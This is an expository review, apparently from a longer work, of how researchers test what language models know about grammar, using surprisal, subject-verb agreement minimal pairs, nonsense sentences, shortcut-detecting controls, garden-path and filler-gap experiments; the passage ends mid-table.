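# Behavioral tests and internal mechanisms as evidence of what language models know about grammar

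## Grammar tests and the inside of a language model

A language model is a computer program that predicts words from other words. Since about 2016, linguists and computer scientists have gathered two kinds of evidence about how much grammar these programs learn from text. Behavioral evidence comes only from a model's outputs, including the probabilities it assigns to words. Researchers borrowed most behavioral tests from psycholinguistics, the experimental study of how people produce and understand language. Internal evidence comes from the numbers a model computes on the way to its output, or from the stored numbers that govern the computation. Anyone with a copy of a model can inspect all of these numbers, whereas psychologists cannot read a speaker's grammar off the speaker's brain. However, it is not obvious how much internal evidence adds to a good behavioral test.

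### From next words to surprisal

Given the beginning of a text, a language model returns a probability for each word that might come next. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) write in *Speech and Language Processing* that after "So long and thanks for", a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" 0.08. (Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference rarely matters for common English words.) Before training, the model guesses at random. After each guess, the training procedure compares the prediction with the actual next word and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its predictions. Nobody needs to mark subjects or verbs in the training text.

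The probability of a whole sentence follows by multiplication:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one word given all the words before it. Since the product soon becomes very small, researchers usually work with logarithms. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability in context:

S(w) = −log₂ P(w | preceding words)

With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits. Suppose that after "the keys to the cabinet" a model gives "are" a probability of 1/4 and "is" a probability of 1/16. Then "are" has a surprisal of 2 bits and "is" a surprisal of 4 bits, and the gap of 2 bits means that the model gives "are" four times the probability of "is". The surprisal of a sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its words, because surprisal is a logarithm and the words' probabilities multiply. If two sentences share a beginning,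 that beginning adds the same amount to both sums and cancels when they are compared. Words after the verb can add different amounts, even when they are the same in both sentences, because the model predicts them from different contexts. This is one reason many experiments compare only the two verb forms.

Surprisal also lets researchers compare models with human readers. People tend to spend longer on words they did not expect, and their reading times may be roughly proportional to surprisal. *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (Futrell et al., 2019) therefore treats a model's surprisal as the counterpart of a person's reading time, so that models can be tested with the kinds of experiments psychologists designed for readers.

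### The keys to the cabinet

Subject-verb agreement is the rule that a verb's form matches the number of its subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". The rule is trivial when the subject and verb are next to each other. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", however, the singular noun "cabinet" comes between them, and matching the verb to the nearest noun would wrongly give "is". A noun that comes between the subject and verb and differs from the subject in number is called an attractor.

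Looking back a fixed number of words doesn't help either, because there is no limit to how long a subject can be. In "the ratio of men who survive to the women and children who survive is", three plural nouns and two verbs separate "ratio" from its verb. To choose "is", a reader has to work out which noun heads the subject, and that depends on how the words are grouped.

The clearest example is a pair of sentence beginnings that differ in one word. After "the toys of the boy", the next verb should be plural because its subject is "toys" ("the toys of the boy are broken"). After "the toys that the boy", the next verb should be singular because its subject is "boy" ("the toys that the boy likes"). Both beginnings have the same nouns in the same order, so a rule based only on the sequence of nouns can't get both right. The pattern comes from *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive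 Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016), which began the tradition of testing neural networks on agreement. A program could still pass this test without a grasp of structure if it had the extra rule "after 'that', agree with the nearest noun". Much of the difficulty in this field is telling whether a model has grasped how sentences are built or has only learned a long enough list of such cues.

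### People get it wrong too

Native speakers of English know the agreement rule but still break it fairly often. Bock and Miller (1991), in *Broken Agreement*, provoked such errors in the laboratory. They played recorded sentence beginnings to 40 undergraduates, who had to repeat each one quickly and complete it as they liked. Each student heard 32 critical beginnings among simple fillers. The two nouns differed in number in half of the 32 ("the key to the cabinets") and matched in the other half ("the key to the cabinet").

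Of the 1,280 responses, 63 (4.9%) contained an agreement error. Nine in ten of these errors came after nouns that differed in number. Beginnings with a singular subject and a plural attractor, such as "the key to the cabinets", led to 50 errors in 320 responses, about 16%. Beginnings with a plural subject and a singular attractor led to only 7 in 320. The field's favorite example, "the keys to the cabinet", is of this second type, which people find easy. The imbalance also holds outside the laboratory. Bock and Miller cite an earlier count of attraction errors in the examination papers of English students, in which 38 of 46 involved a plural attractor.

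An old explanation for agreement errors was that speakers forget the number of the subject when the verb comes late. Bock and Miller tested this by lengthening the phrase between subject and verb, as in "the key to the ornate Victorian cabinets". The longer beginnings were harder to repeat correctly, but after a singular subject with a plural attractor, the short and long versions produced 25 errors each. Nearness to the verb does not explain the errors either. *Distinct Mechanisms Underlie Attraction Errors and Variable Agreement with Coordination* (Keung, 2017) cites an earlier finding that speakers can make more errors after "the helicopter for the flights over the canyon" than after "the helicopter for the flight over the canyons", even though the plural noun is further from the verb in the first. Speakers who made the verb agree with the nearest noun would show the opposite pattern,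 and they would make an error whenever that noun differed in number from the subject, not just in a small minority of cases.

The effect extends beyond English and beyond speaking. *Constructing Subject-Verb Agreement in Speech* reports that mismatching nouns raised the number of errors in Italian, and *Agreement attraction in comprehension*, by Wagers, Lau and Phillips, examines the effect in sentence comprehension.

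### Inferring a grammar nobody can see

Linguists can observe what a speaker says but not the grammar behind it, so they infer the grammar from indirect evidence. They ask speakers whether a sentence sounds acceptable, assuming that people tend to find grammatical sentences more acceptable than ungrammatical ones. Psychologists also use measures such as reading time.

All of these signs respond to many things besides grammar. A sentence can sound bad because it is long, because its words are rare or because it describes something absurd. Researchers control for these factors with minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one small respect that makes one grammatical and the other not. For example, changing "are" to "is" in "the keys to the cabinet are on the table" makes the sentence ungrammatical but leaves its topic and length the same, so a difference in how people respond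 to the two versions most likely comes from the verb. Minimal pairs also help in testing models, whose probabilities likewise depend on length, word frequency and subject matter. The control is imperfect for models because "are" and "is" differ in frequency, so careful experimenters balance their materials to make each form correct equally often.

Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky try to infer competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of the language. Performance is the use of that knowledge on a given occasion, and it suffers from limited memory, distraction and slips. On this view, the students who said "the key to the cabinets are" still knew the agreement rule but misapplied it under time pressure. The distinction is useful, although it can sound like an excuse for any awkward result. Bock and Miller describe a 1972 study of four-year-olds who marked agreement correctly on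 94% of the verbs they produced. When the same children had to choose which of two pictures went with "is singing" or "are singing", they did no better than chance. The picture test alone would have suggested that they did not know the rule.

It is less clear whether the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models, which do not get tired or distracted. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, suggests that the closest analogue to a performance error may be a case in which a model has the capacity to compute the right answer but a competing internal process overrides it. A critic could fairly object that this makes a model's failures easy to explain away unless someone can demonstrate the unused capacity. Millière also warns against the opposite habit of excusing human errors as performance errors while treating every model error as evidence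 of a lack of competence.

### What is inside

A language model is a neural network that turns each word into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list from the previous one by multiplying, adding and applying a simple function. Each position in a list is called a unit, and the number it holds is its activation. Activations change with every sentence, while the parameters stay fixed once training ends.

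A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running state, its hidden layer. At each word it computes the new state from the word and the previous state:

hₜ = g(U hₜ₋₁ + W xₜ)

Here xₜ is the list of numbers for the current word, hₜ₋₁ is the previous state, U and W are tables of parameters, and g is a simple function that the network applies to each number. Everything the network retains about earlier words has to fit into h. In practice h tends to reflect the most recent words, which Jurafsky and Martin show is a problem for agreement in the sentence "The flights the airline was canceling were full." Predicting "was" right after "airline" is easy, but predicting "were" is hard because the plural "flights" is far back and the singular "airline" is closer.

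The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network that deals with this problem by adding a second running list of numbers and a set of gates. A gate multiplies each number in a list by a value between 0 and 1, which keeps the number if it is near 1 and erases it if it is near 0. One gate controls what the network deletes from the second list, another what it adds to that list, and a third what it passes to the hidden layer at the current word. In principle, an LSTM could store "plural" at "keys", keep it through "to the cabinet" and pass it to the hidden layer at the verb.

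The Transformer, the architecture behind virtually all current language models, relies mainly on attention, so it does not have to compress earlier words into one running state. For each word, an attention head computes a weight for every word available to it and combines those words' lists of numbers in proportion to the weights. At "cabinet", just before the verb, a head can therefore take information directly from "keys", however many words lie between them. A model has many heads in each of many layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers with 96 heads each.

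Models also differ in which words they use to make a prediction. An autoregressive model, such as GPT-3, predicts each word from the words to its left and can generate text by adding one word after another. A masked model predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. The best-known masked model is BERT, a Transformer from 2018 whose original version has 12 layers with 12 heads each. BERT's training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, hides most of these and trains the model to predict the originals, as Jurafsky and Martin describe. In a grammar test, an autoregressive model has to predict "is" or "are" before it has processed "on the table", while a masked model can use the whole rest of the sentence, including any later word that shows whether the subject is singular or plural.

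Researchers use three basic tools to look inside these networks. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, from a model's activations. An ablation disables part of a model, for example by setting a unit to zero, to see what the output loses. An intervention, in the broad sense, is any deliberate change to a model's internal state made to observe its effect on the output.

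### Three different claims

Someone who reports that a model "knows" subject-verb agreement may mean any of the following:

1. On the sentences tested, the model finds the right verb form more probable than the wrong one.
2. It would do so on untested sentences of the same kind.
3. It does so by a process that uses the structure of the sentence.

An accuracy score establishes only how a model did on the tested sentences. Extending the result to untested sentences is ordinary statistical inference, and it is safe enough if the test sentences are a fair sample of their kind. But a model can succeed on one kind of sentence through a shortcut, a simple rule that gives right answers on many sentences without using their structure. For example, a program that makes every verb agree with the first noun in the sentence would score 100% on a thousand sentences built like "the keys to the cabinet are",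 and 100% on the next thousand. It would fail on "the toys that the boy likes", where the verb agrees with the second noun, but the failure would show up only if someone thought to test such sentences. The worry is greater with real models, because their training text is so vast that it may support shortcuts nobody has thought of. This worry was still current in 2026, when the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* started from the question of whether success on language tasks reflects linguistic abstraction or surface patterns.

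Errors on a grammar test also don't show that a model lacks access to sentence structure. Bock and Miller's students made agreement errors in about one in six responses to beginnings like "the key to the cabinets", and few linguists would conclude that these students had no access to sentence structure. The same error rate in a model would not by itself show how the model chooses its verbs.

The phrase "uses the structure of the sentence" is also somewhat vague. In the stronger sense, it means that the model computes something like the full tree of phrases and clauses that a linguist would draw. In the weaker sense, it means only that the model finds the noun that heads the subject, whatever words separate it from the verb, and takes the verb's number from that noun because it is the head. A model could do this without having anything resembling a tree. Most of the evidence on agreement,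 behavioral or internal, concerns the weaker sense.

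## Agreement experiments and the search for shortcuts

### A million sentences from Wikipedia

Linzen and colleagues asked whether a neural network with no built-in grammar could learn subject-verb agreement from ordinary text. They took about 1.35 million sentences with present-tense verbs from the English Wikipedia. The network's task was to predict whether each verb was singular or plural from the words before it. They used 9% of the sentences for training, 1% to monitor training and 90% for testing. The large test set gave them enough examples of rare sentence types, such as those with four attractors, to measure errors on each type separately. The network, an LSTM with just 50 units, received every word as an arbitrary symbol, so it could not use the final "s" of "cabinets" and had to learn from context which nouns were plural.

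They trained this kind of network on four tasks. In number prediction, it learned directly to label the upcoming verb as singular or plural, and it made errors on 0.83% of the test problems. In verb inflection, it also received the verb and had to choose between, say, "write" and "writes", with 0.8% errors. In grammaticality judgment, it received whole sentences, half of them with the verb's number flipped, and the training labels said only whether each sentence was grammatical, without marking the mistake. Errors rose to 2.5%. In language modeling, it learned only to predict the next word, and in 6.78% of cases it failed to give the verb form in the original sentence a higher probability than the other form.

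All four scores look good, but most of the test was easy. Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018) reused the test set in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better* and found that 94.7% of the sentences had no attractors. A program that always matched the verb to the nearest preceding noun or pronoun would get all of those right. Its overall error rate would be about 5%, lower than the language model's. The sentences that could show whether a network uses structure are too rare to affect the average much.

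Linzen and colleagues dealt with this problem by reporting errors separately for the hard sentences and by training comparison networks that received only the nouns of each sentence, in their original order. The network that received only common nouns had an error rate of 4.2%, and the one that also received pronouns and names had an error rate of 4.5%, so the sequence of nouns is enough to get about 95% of cases right. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, however, the noun-only networks had error rates of 46.4% and 40%, compared with only about 6% for the full network. With four attractors, the error rate rose to 17.6% for the full network and to as much as 84% for the noun-only networks.

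The full network must therefore have used the other words too, and not only learned which sequences of singular and plural nouns tend to go with which verb. This does not show that it worked out how the sentence is built, and some of its errors suggest that it relied heavily on function words such as "that". Among sentences with exactly one attractor, its error rate was 3.2% when no relative clause came between the subject and the verb, and 9.9% when one did and began with a word like "that" ("the landmarks that this article lists here are"). The error rate rose to 25% when the writer had left out "that", even though this doesn't change the structure of the sentence. The network also made errors after verbs that look like plural nouns. In "the ship that the player drives has", it predicted a plural verb although the sentence contains no plural noun, perhaps because "drives" can be one.

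The language model did much worse on the hard sentences. In one sample it got 32.6% of the sentences with a single attractor wrong, and in the most difficult cases it did worse than chance. Its small size was an obvious possible explanation, since predicting any of 10,000 words is much harder for 50 units than choosing between two labels. Linzen and colleagues therefore tested a Google language model with over a billion parameters, then among the best in the world. It got 28.5% of the same one-attractor sentences wrong, and with four attractors it did worse than a program that always answered "singular". They concluded that word prediction alone was too weak a training signal for agreement and that a network needed explicit instruction in grammar. This also counted against such networks as models of how children learn, since nobody labels verbs for children.

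### Agreement in nonsense

Besides using word order, a network can find the right verb form through meaning. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", it may have learned that dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't, and so not need to know which noun is the subject. *How much syntax do neural networks learn?* (Pulman, 2018) recounts an experiment by Bernardy and Lappin that gave some reason to suspect this. They kept only the 100 most frequent words and replaced all others with their parts of speech, hoping to push networks toward abstract grammar, but the networks learned agreement less well.

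Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, instead removed semantic clues at test time. They trained LSTMs purely on word prediction, using 90 million words of Wikipedia text for each of four languages. They then took sentences from collections that linguists had already analyzed, choosing only those with at least three words between the two that had to agree. From each sentence they made nine nonsense versions by swapping every content word for a random one of the same grammatical type. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The network still had to prefer "finds" to "find", but the meaning of the other words could no longer help it.

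The table gives the percentage of correct choices, averaged over the five best networks in each language. For comparison, it includes an LSTM limited to a five-word window and a rule that always picks the more frequent form.

| | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, original sentences | 92.1 | 81.0 | 94.7 | 96.1 |
| LSTM, nonsense sentences | 85.5 | 74.1 | 80.8 | 88.8 |
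| Five-word LSTM, nonsense | 78.0 | 58.2 | 77.5 | 85.7 |
| More frequent form, nonsense | 54.1 | 42.5 | 63.1 | 54.0 |

The full LSTM's accuracy was 7 to 14 points lower on nonsense sentences than on the originals, but it stayed well above that of the frequency rule in every language. The researchers also tested native Italian speakers online, showing them the same Italian sentences up to the critical word and asking them to choose between that word's singular and plural forms. People scored 94.5% on the original sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense, while the network scored 92.1% and 85.5%. Because people lost about as much accuracy as the network did, a drop on nonsense is not in itself a sign of shallow learning.

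The English result is the weakest, and it rests on only 41 original sentences of two types. When a clause came between subject and verb, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 68.7% in the nonsense versions, which suggests that the model had relied a good deal on meaning. The average obscures this drop because accuracy on the other type, two verbs joined by a word like "and", rose from 67.5% to 82.5%. Gulordava and colleagues attribute the low original score to ambiguous sentences like "if you have any questions or need", where "needs" would also be acceptable as a noun.

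In Russian, the five-word network came within about three points of the full LSTM on nonsense sentences. The words that had to agree were on average only about four words apart, so both often fitted into the network's window, and in languages with rich word endings a nearby adjective may also show the number. The test therefore didn't always require agreement over a long distance, even though the distances were longer than usual.

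### Word prediction turns out to be enough

Gulordava and colleagues also tested their English network on the 2016 test set, after removing any sentences that appeared in its training text. It did far better than the best language model of the 2016 study and came close to the network trained directly on verb number. Kuncoro and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion and identified one of the reasons. They trained language models of different sizes on the 2016 data, which had only about 142,000 training sentences. According to a blog post by Jia (2019), a model with 350 units had an error rate of 1.3% with no attractor, 3.0% with one and about 14% with four. With four attractors, the error rate was about 70% for the 2016 language model and 17.6% for the 2016 network trained only on verb number.

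These results overturned the claim that word prediction is too weak a signal. The earlier failure came from a small and poorly tuned network. It is less clear why Google's very large model also failed. Kuncoro and colleagues found that a model trained mostly on news did somewhat worse on the Wikipedia test than their own model, and they concluded that the kind of text and the training settings matter as well as size. A behavioral failure shows that one model has not learned something, but it takes much more evidence to show that a training method cannot teach it.

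Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's quality, reflected little of the improvement. It is the number of equally likely next words that would leave a model as uncertain as it is on real text, so lower is better. When Kuncoro and colleagues went from 50 to 150 units, perplexity improved by only about 10%, while errors on the hard sentences fell substantially. They also tested a network that groups words into phrases as it goes along and builds its representation of each phrase from the parts. It had a worse perplexity than their plain LSTM (77.9 against 72.6) but made fewer agreement errors when there were several attractors. Merely adding grammatical labels to the training text of an ordinary LSTM had little effect. Gulordava and colleagues, however, found that perplexity predicted agreement accuracy fairly well across their own LSTMs, so the two measures are related, but a model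 with better perplexity does not always make fewer agreement errors.

Transformers soon did even better. Jia cites a test in which BERT's error rate was only 3–4% with anywhere from one to four attractors, although BERT had the advantage of reading the words after the verb. However, Mitchell and Bowers found in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously* that recurrent networks also learn agreement in sentence structures that occur in no human language and that people struggle to process, so success on these tests doesn't show that networks learn agreement the way children do.

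### Sentences made to order

Sentences from Wikipedia or linguists' collections contain whatever coincidental patterns their writers introduced. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, instead wrote templates and used a program to fill them with words, producing about 350,000 minimal pairs. This approach, called targeted syntactic evaluation, lets researchers balance the materials. For example, the set includes versions of "the farmer near the parents smiles" with all four combinations of singular and plural nouns. Marvin and Linzen compared the probabilities of whole sentences, so they could test not only agreement but also reflexive pronouns such as "himself", which must match a noun in the right part of the sentence, and words like "ever", which normally need a negative word such as "no" in the right position.

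They tested an LSTM similar to Gulordava's, trained on the same Wikipedia text, and asked people online which sentence of each pair was more acceptable. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, with the grammatical sentence (or its beginning) as an example.

| Construction | Example | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | the author laughs | 94 | 96 |
| Subject of an embedded sentence | the bankers knew the officer smiles | 99 | 93 |
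| Two verbs, short | the senator smiles and laughs | 90 | 94 |
| Two verbs, long | the manager writes in a journal every day and likes | 61 | 82 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | the farmer near the parents smiles | 57 | 85 |
| Across a subject relative clause | the officers that love the skater smile | 56 | 88 |
| Across an object relative clause | the farmer that the parents love swims | 50 | 85 |
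| The same without "that" | the farmer the parents love swims | 52 | 82 |
| Inside an object relative clause | the farmer that the parents love | 84 | 78 |
| The same without "that" | the farmer the parents love | 71 | 79 |
| Simple reflexive | the senators embarrassed themselves | 83 | 96 |
| Reflexive in an embedded sentence | the bankers thought the pilot embarrassed himself | 86 | 91 |
| Reflexive across a relative clause | the manager that the architects like doubted himself | 55 | 87 |
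| Simple "ever" | no students have ever lived here | 40 | 98 |
| "Ever" across a relative clause | no authors that the security guards like have ever been famous | 41 | 81 |

The LSTM did well when the subject was right next to its verb, but hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing when a phrase or clause separated them. People also found the long-distance cases harder, but still scored above 80%. Extra training in labeling each word's grammatical role helped the network in several constructions. Its accuracy rose from 56% to 74% across a subject relative clause, for example, but only from 50% to 57% across an object relative clause.

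A network can score 50% without guessing. In this set the nearest noun has the same number as the subject exactly half the time, so a program that always followed the nearest noun would also score 50% across an object relative clause. Marvin and Linzen broke the score down by the number of each noun. The LSTM was right 83% of the time when both nouns were singular, but only 18% of the time when a plural subject was followed by a singular noun ("the authors that the minister likes laugh"). Following the nearest noun could explain these two results, but the LSTM was right only 50% of the time when both nouns were plural, even though matching either noun would have given the right verb. It seems to have favored verbs that matched the nearest noun and also singular verbs in general.

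Marvin and Linzen think their sentences are probably harder than those of Gulordava and colleagues, whose English network scored 81% on real sentences and 74% on nonsense. The table therefore doesn't necessarily refute the earlier result. The scoring method may also have contributed to the difference. Marvin and Linzen report that in sentences with object relative clauses, the LSTM typically gave the grammatical verb a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, even though it often failed to do the same for the whole sentence.

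Scoring whole sentences distorted the results more in the tests with "ever". The alternative to "no students have ever lived here" was "most students have ever lived here", and the two sentences start with different words. The network gave "ever" a higher probability in the grammatical sentence, but not by enough to offset the higher probability of the rest of the ungrammatical one. Marvin and Linzen acknowledge that these pairs were less successful as minimal pairs than the agreement pairs.

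### Following the first noun

The good results on Wikipedia sentences could also have come from matching every verb to the first noun or pronoun, because English subjects usually come early. The nonsense sentences don't rule out this shortcut, because they replace words without changing the word order. In "it stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", matching "finds" to "it" still gives the right answer.

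Kuncoro and colleagues checked how often the shortcut would work in the 2016 test set. In around 80% of the sentences with more than one attractor, the noun that determined the verb was also the first noun in the sentence. Matching the verb to the first noun would therefore solve most of the sentences that had seemed the most demanding test of structure. The researchers then ran a control test that broke the link between being first and being the subject, as happens naturally in a sentence like "in the drawer the keys are". They concluded that first nouns had confounded the LSTM's earlier results, and that such controls are needed to distinguish a model that has learned the right generalization from one that has picked up surface cues.

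However, a first-noun rule can't fully explain how LSTMs handle agreement. Marvin and Linzen's LSTM scored 99% on sentences like "the bankers knew the officer smiles", where the verb should agree with the second noun, and they took this as evidence against the rule. The same LSTM scored 50% across an object relative clause, where following the first noun would have given 100%, so if anything it relied too little on the first noun. Different LSTMs may have learned to use different cues, or one LSTM may combine several cues whose strength depends on the sentence.

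In *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*, Linzen and Leonard (2018) found a subtler shortcut by comparing the errors that people and networks made on the same materials. Their networks were LSTMs trained directly on verb number, not language models. They gave 384 people sentence beginnings such as "the demo tape from the popular rock singers" and "the demo tape that promoted the rock singers" and asked them to choose between "is" and "are". Both people and networks made more errors after attractors, especially plural ones, which matched the pattern Bock and Miller had found. But people made slightly fewer errors when the attractor was inside a relative clause than in a prepositional phrase, while the networks made many more.

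In a second experiment, the sentence beginnings had two nouns after the subject, as in "the bird that ate the worms near the trees". People's errors depended on whether the noun nearer the subject ("worms") was singular or plural, and the number of the second noun ("trees") made no significant difference. For the networks, the effects of the two attractors added up. When the researchers moved the relative clause to the end, closer to the verb ("the bird near the trees that eats the worms"), the networks' error rate more than doubled.

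Linzen and Leonard suspected that the networks relied on the fact that relative clauses are usually short. They tested this with beginnings of increasing length:

- the lion that the tigers
- the lion that the hungry tigers
- the lion that the extremely hungry tigers

The next verb should be plural in all three, because its subject is "tigers", the noun right before it. Yet the longer the clause, the more often the networks wrongly predicted a singular verb, in agreement with "lion". After the researchers added "ate", which completes the clause, the next verb should agree with "lion", and here the networks did better as the clause got longer. A network that tracked where the clause began and ended would have shown neither trend. These networks behaved roughly as if they followed the rule "after 'that', agree with the nearest noun", but the rule's effect weakened over a few words and they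 fell back on agreeing with the first noun.

Better behavioral tests exposed these shortcuts. Kuncoro and colleagues changed the position of the first noun, and Linzen and Leonard changed the length of a clause. Inspecting the network's activations may have helped researchers decide what to look for, since plots of individual units in the 2016 paper had already given some indication that the effect of "that" fades over a long clause. But neither test required access to those activations.

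In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found the same thing outside agreement, in models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The models, including BERT, did well on the standard test, but the researchers suspected that the models were mostly checking whether the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. This works surprisingly often, but it fails when the first sentence is "the doctor near the actor danced" and the second is "the actor danced". So the researchers built a test set in which such rules gave the wrong answer half the time. In most of the cases where the rules failed, the models' accuracy was close to zero.

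### All verbs or only the likely ones

The tests so far varied sentence structure more than word choice. Marvin and Linzen found that word choice matters even in simple sentences with one noun, where their LSTM was right 100% of the time with "is" and "are" but only 60% of the time with "swims". *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of experiments on language models, also notes that performance on long-distance agreement varies with the particular nouns and verbs. The usual tests include only a handful of verbs, so a high score might reflect either a general rule for verbs or familiarity with a few common ones.

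Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, point out that researchers may want to know two different things. A linguist may ask whether a model applies the agreement rule systematically, to any verb at all. An engineer may ask whether the text that the model produces is likely to be grammatical, in which case verbs that it would hardly ever produce don't matter. The standard score answers neither question directly. For a given sentence beginning c and a verb v with correct form v₊ and wrong form v₋, it is simply

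1 if P(v₊ | c) > P(v₋ | c), and 0 otherwise,

averaged over the few verbs in the test. Newman and colleagues replaced it with two scores, both computed over a large set of verbs. The equally weighted score is the proportion of all those verbs for which the model prefers the correct form, however improbable the verb. The model-weighted score is the share of probability that goes to correct forms:

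Σ P(v₊ | c) / Σ [P(v₊ | c) + P(v₋ | c)]

where both sums run over all the verbs.

*Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation*, Newman's shorter account of the work, gives an example with two verbs, "be" and "exist". Suppose that after "the keys to the cabinet" a model gives "are" a probability of 0.6, "is" 0.05, "exist" 0.1 and "exists" 0.25. A standard test using only "is" and "are" would give the model a perfect score of 1. The equally weighted score is 0.5, because the model gets "be" right and "exist" wrong. The model-weighted score is 0.7, the chance that a verb sampled from the model is grammatical.

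Newman and colleagues compiled 3,562 verbs and tested four Transformers: two versions of BERT, a related masked model called RoBERTa, and GPT-2, an autoregressive model. They used templates from Marvin and Linzen and from BLiMP, a larger collection of minimal pairs. The table shows some results for one version of BERT.

| Construction | Standard score | Equally weighted | Model-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
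| Simple agreement | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Subject of an embedded sentence | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Across an object relative clause | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| BLiMP agreement pairs | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

For all four models, the equally weighted score was almost always lower than the standard one. The few verbs in the standard tests were therefore not a representative sample of English verbs, and the standard scores overestimated how systematically the models apply the rule. This weakens the inference from tested to untested sentences, regardless of how the models arrive at their answers. The model-weighted scores were mostly higher than the equally weighted ones, and the models did up to 40% better on verbs they rated as likely in the context than on unlikely ones.

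Testing only a few verbs can also underestimate a model. For "the senators that the skater ___ are young", the standard test used "like", "hate" and "love", and BERT lost a third of the points because it gave "like" a higher probability than "likes". But the verbs to which BERT gave the highest probability there were "meet", "encounter", "see" and "face", and it gave the correct form of all four a higher probability than the incorrect form.

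The test itself may have lowered some scores. GPT-2 is given only the words before the verb, and after "the officer", "experience" could be a noun, as in "the officer experience is overwhelming". This can't explain the masked models' results, because they were also given the end of the sentence. The choice of verbs may also have raised scores somewhat, even the equally weighted ones. To compare the two forms fairly, Newman and colleagues kept only verbs whose singular and plural forms were both single tokens in the model's vocabulary, which left between 980 and 1,265 of the 3,562. Rare verbs are more likely to be split into several tokens, so the excluded verbs were probably harder on average.

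## Surprisal experiments and large test suites

### A clause that must still come

*Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* takes a less direct approach than the agreement tests. Its question is whether a network retains, partway through a sentence, information about what kind of clause it is in and what must still follow. The researchers call this the syntactic state. After "As the doctor studied the textbook", for example, the sentence can't end, because "as" introduces a subordinate clause and a main clause has to follow. The researchers inferred this state from surprisal, much as psychologists infer a reader's from the words at which reading slows down. They wrote 23 items, each in four versions:

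| | A second clause follows | The sentence ends |
|---|---|---|
| With "as" | As the doctor studied the textbook, the nurse walked into the office. | As the doctor studied the textbook. (ungrammatical) |
| Without "as" | The doctor studied the textbook, the nurse walked into the office. (doubtful) | The doctor studied the textbook. |

Each column gives one comparison. If the network has retained the effect of "as", including "as" should lower the surprisal of the words "the nurse walked into the office" and raise the surprisal of ending the sentence after "textbook".

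The researchers ran the experiment on four networks. Two were large LSTMs, one from Google trained on about 800 million tokens and one from Gulordava and colleagues trained on about 90 million. The third was a small LSTM trained on one million tokens. The fourth was a recurrent neural network grammar, the phrase-building kind of network that Kuncoro and colleagues had tested. It was trained on the same million tokens, together with linguists' analyses of the sentences.

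All four networks gave the second clause lower surprisal when the first began with "as", but only Gulordava's LSTM and the network grammar gave significantly higher surprisal to a sentence that ended without a second clause. For the other two, "as" made a second clause more likely but not obligatory. The researchers suggest that learning that the clause is required takes either a lot of text or explicit training on structure. But Google's network was trained on about nine times as much text as Gulordava's and still failed, so the amount of text can't be the whole explanation.

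The words between "as" and the comma are the same in both versions, so a difference in surprisal after the comma means that some trace of "as" remains in the network's internal state. The result doesn't show what form the trace takes, because a network that had learned only "a sentence starting with 'as' needs a comma and more words" would produce the same pattern. In Gulordava's LSTM, the effect weakened as the phrases inserted into the first clause grew longer and more complex, much as the effect of "that" fades in Linzen and Leonard's agreement networks.

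The same study used garden-path sentences, which lead readers into a wrong analysis that a later word rules out. In "the woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet", people first take "brought" as the main verb and have trouble at "tripped". Adding "who was" before "brought" prevents the mistake. Leaving those words out raised the surprisal of "tripped" by 3.6 bits in Gulordava's LSTM, 2.8 in the network grammar, 1.9 in Google's LSTM and 0.3 in the small LSTM.

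The networks only partly matched people. "The woman given the sandwich" should not mislead anyone, since "given" can't be a main verb, yet every network except the smallest still showed a significant effect. In a related construction, people have more trouble when the misleading stretch is longer. The effect shrank with length in two of the networks and didn't change significantly in the other two.

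### Fillers and gaps

In "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise", "what" is understood as the object of "devoured", although the usual object position after the verb is empty. Linguists call "what" the filler, the empty position the gap, and the link between them a filler-gap dependency. A filler and a gap normally require each other. The dependency is an interesting test because a network has to learn something about a missing word.

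Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, tested it with a two-by-two design in which the filler and the gap are each present or absent. The surprisals below, for the phrase "at sunrise", are invented for illustration.

| | No gap | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise: **8 bits** | I know that the lion devoured at sunrise (ungrammatical): **13 bits** |
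| Filler | I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise (ungrammatical): **9 bits** | I know what the lion devoured at sunrise: **10 bits** |

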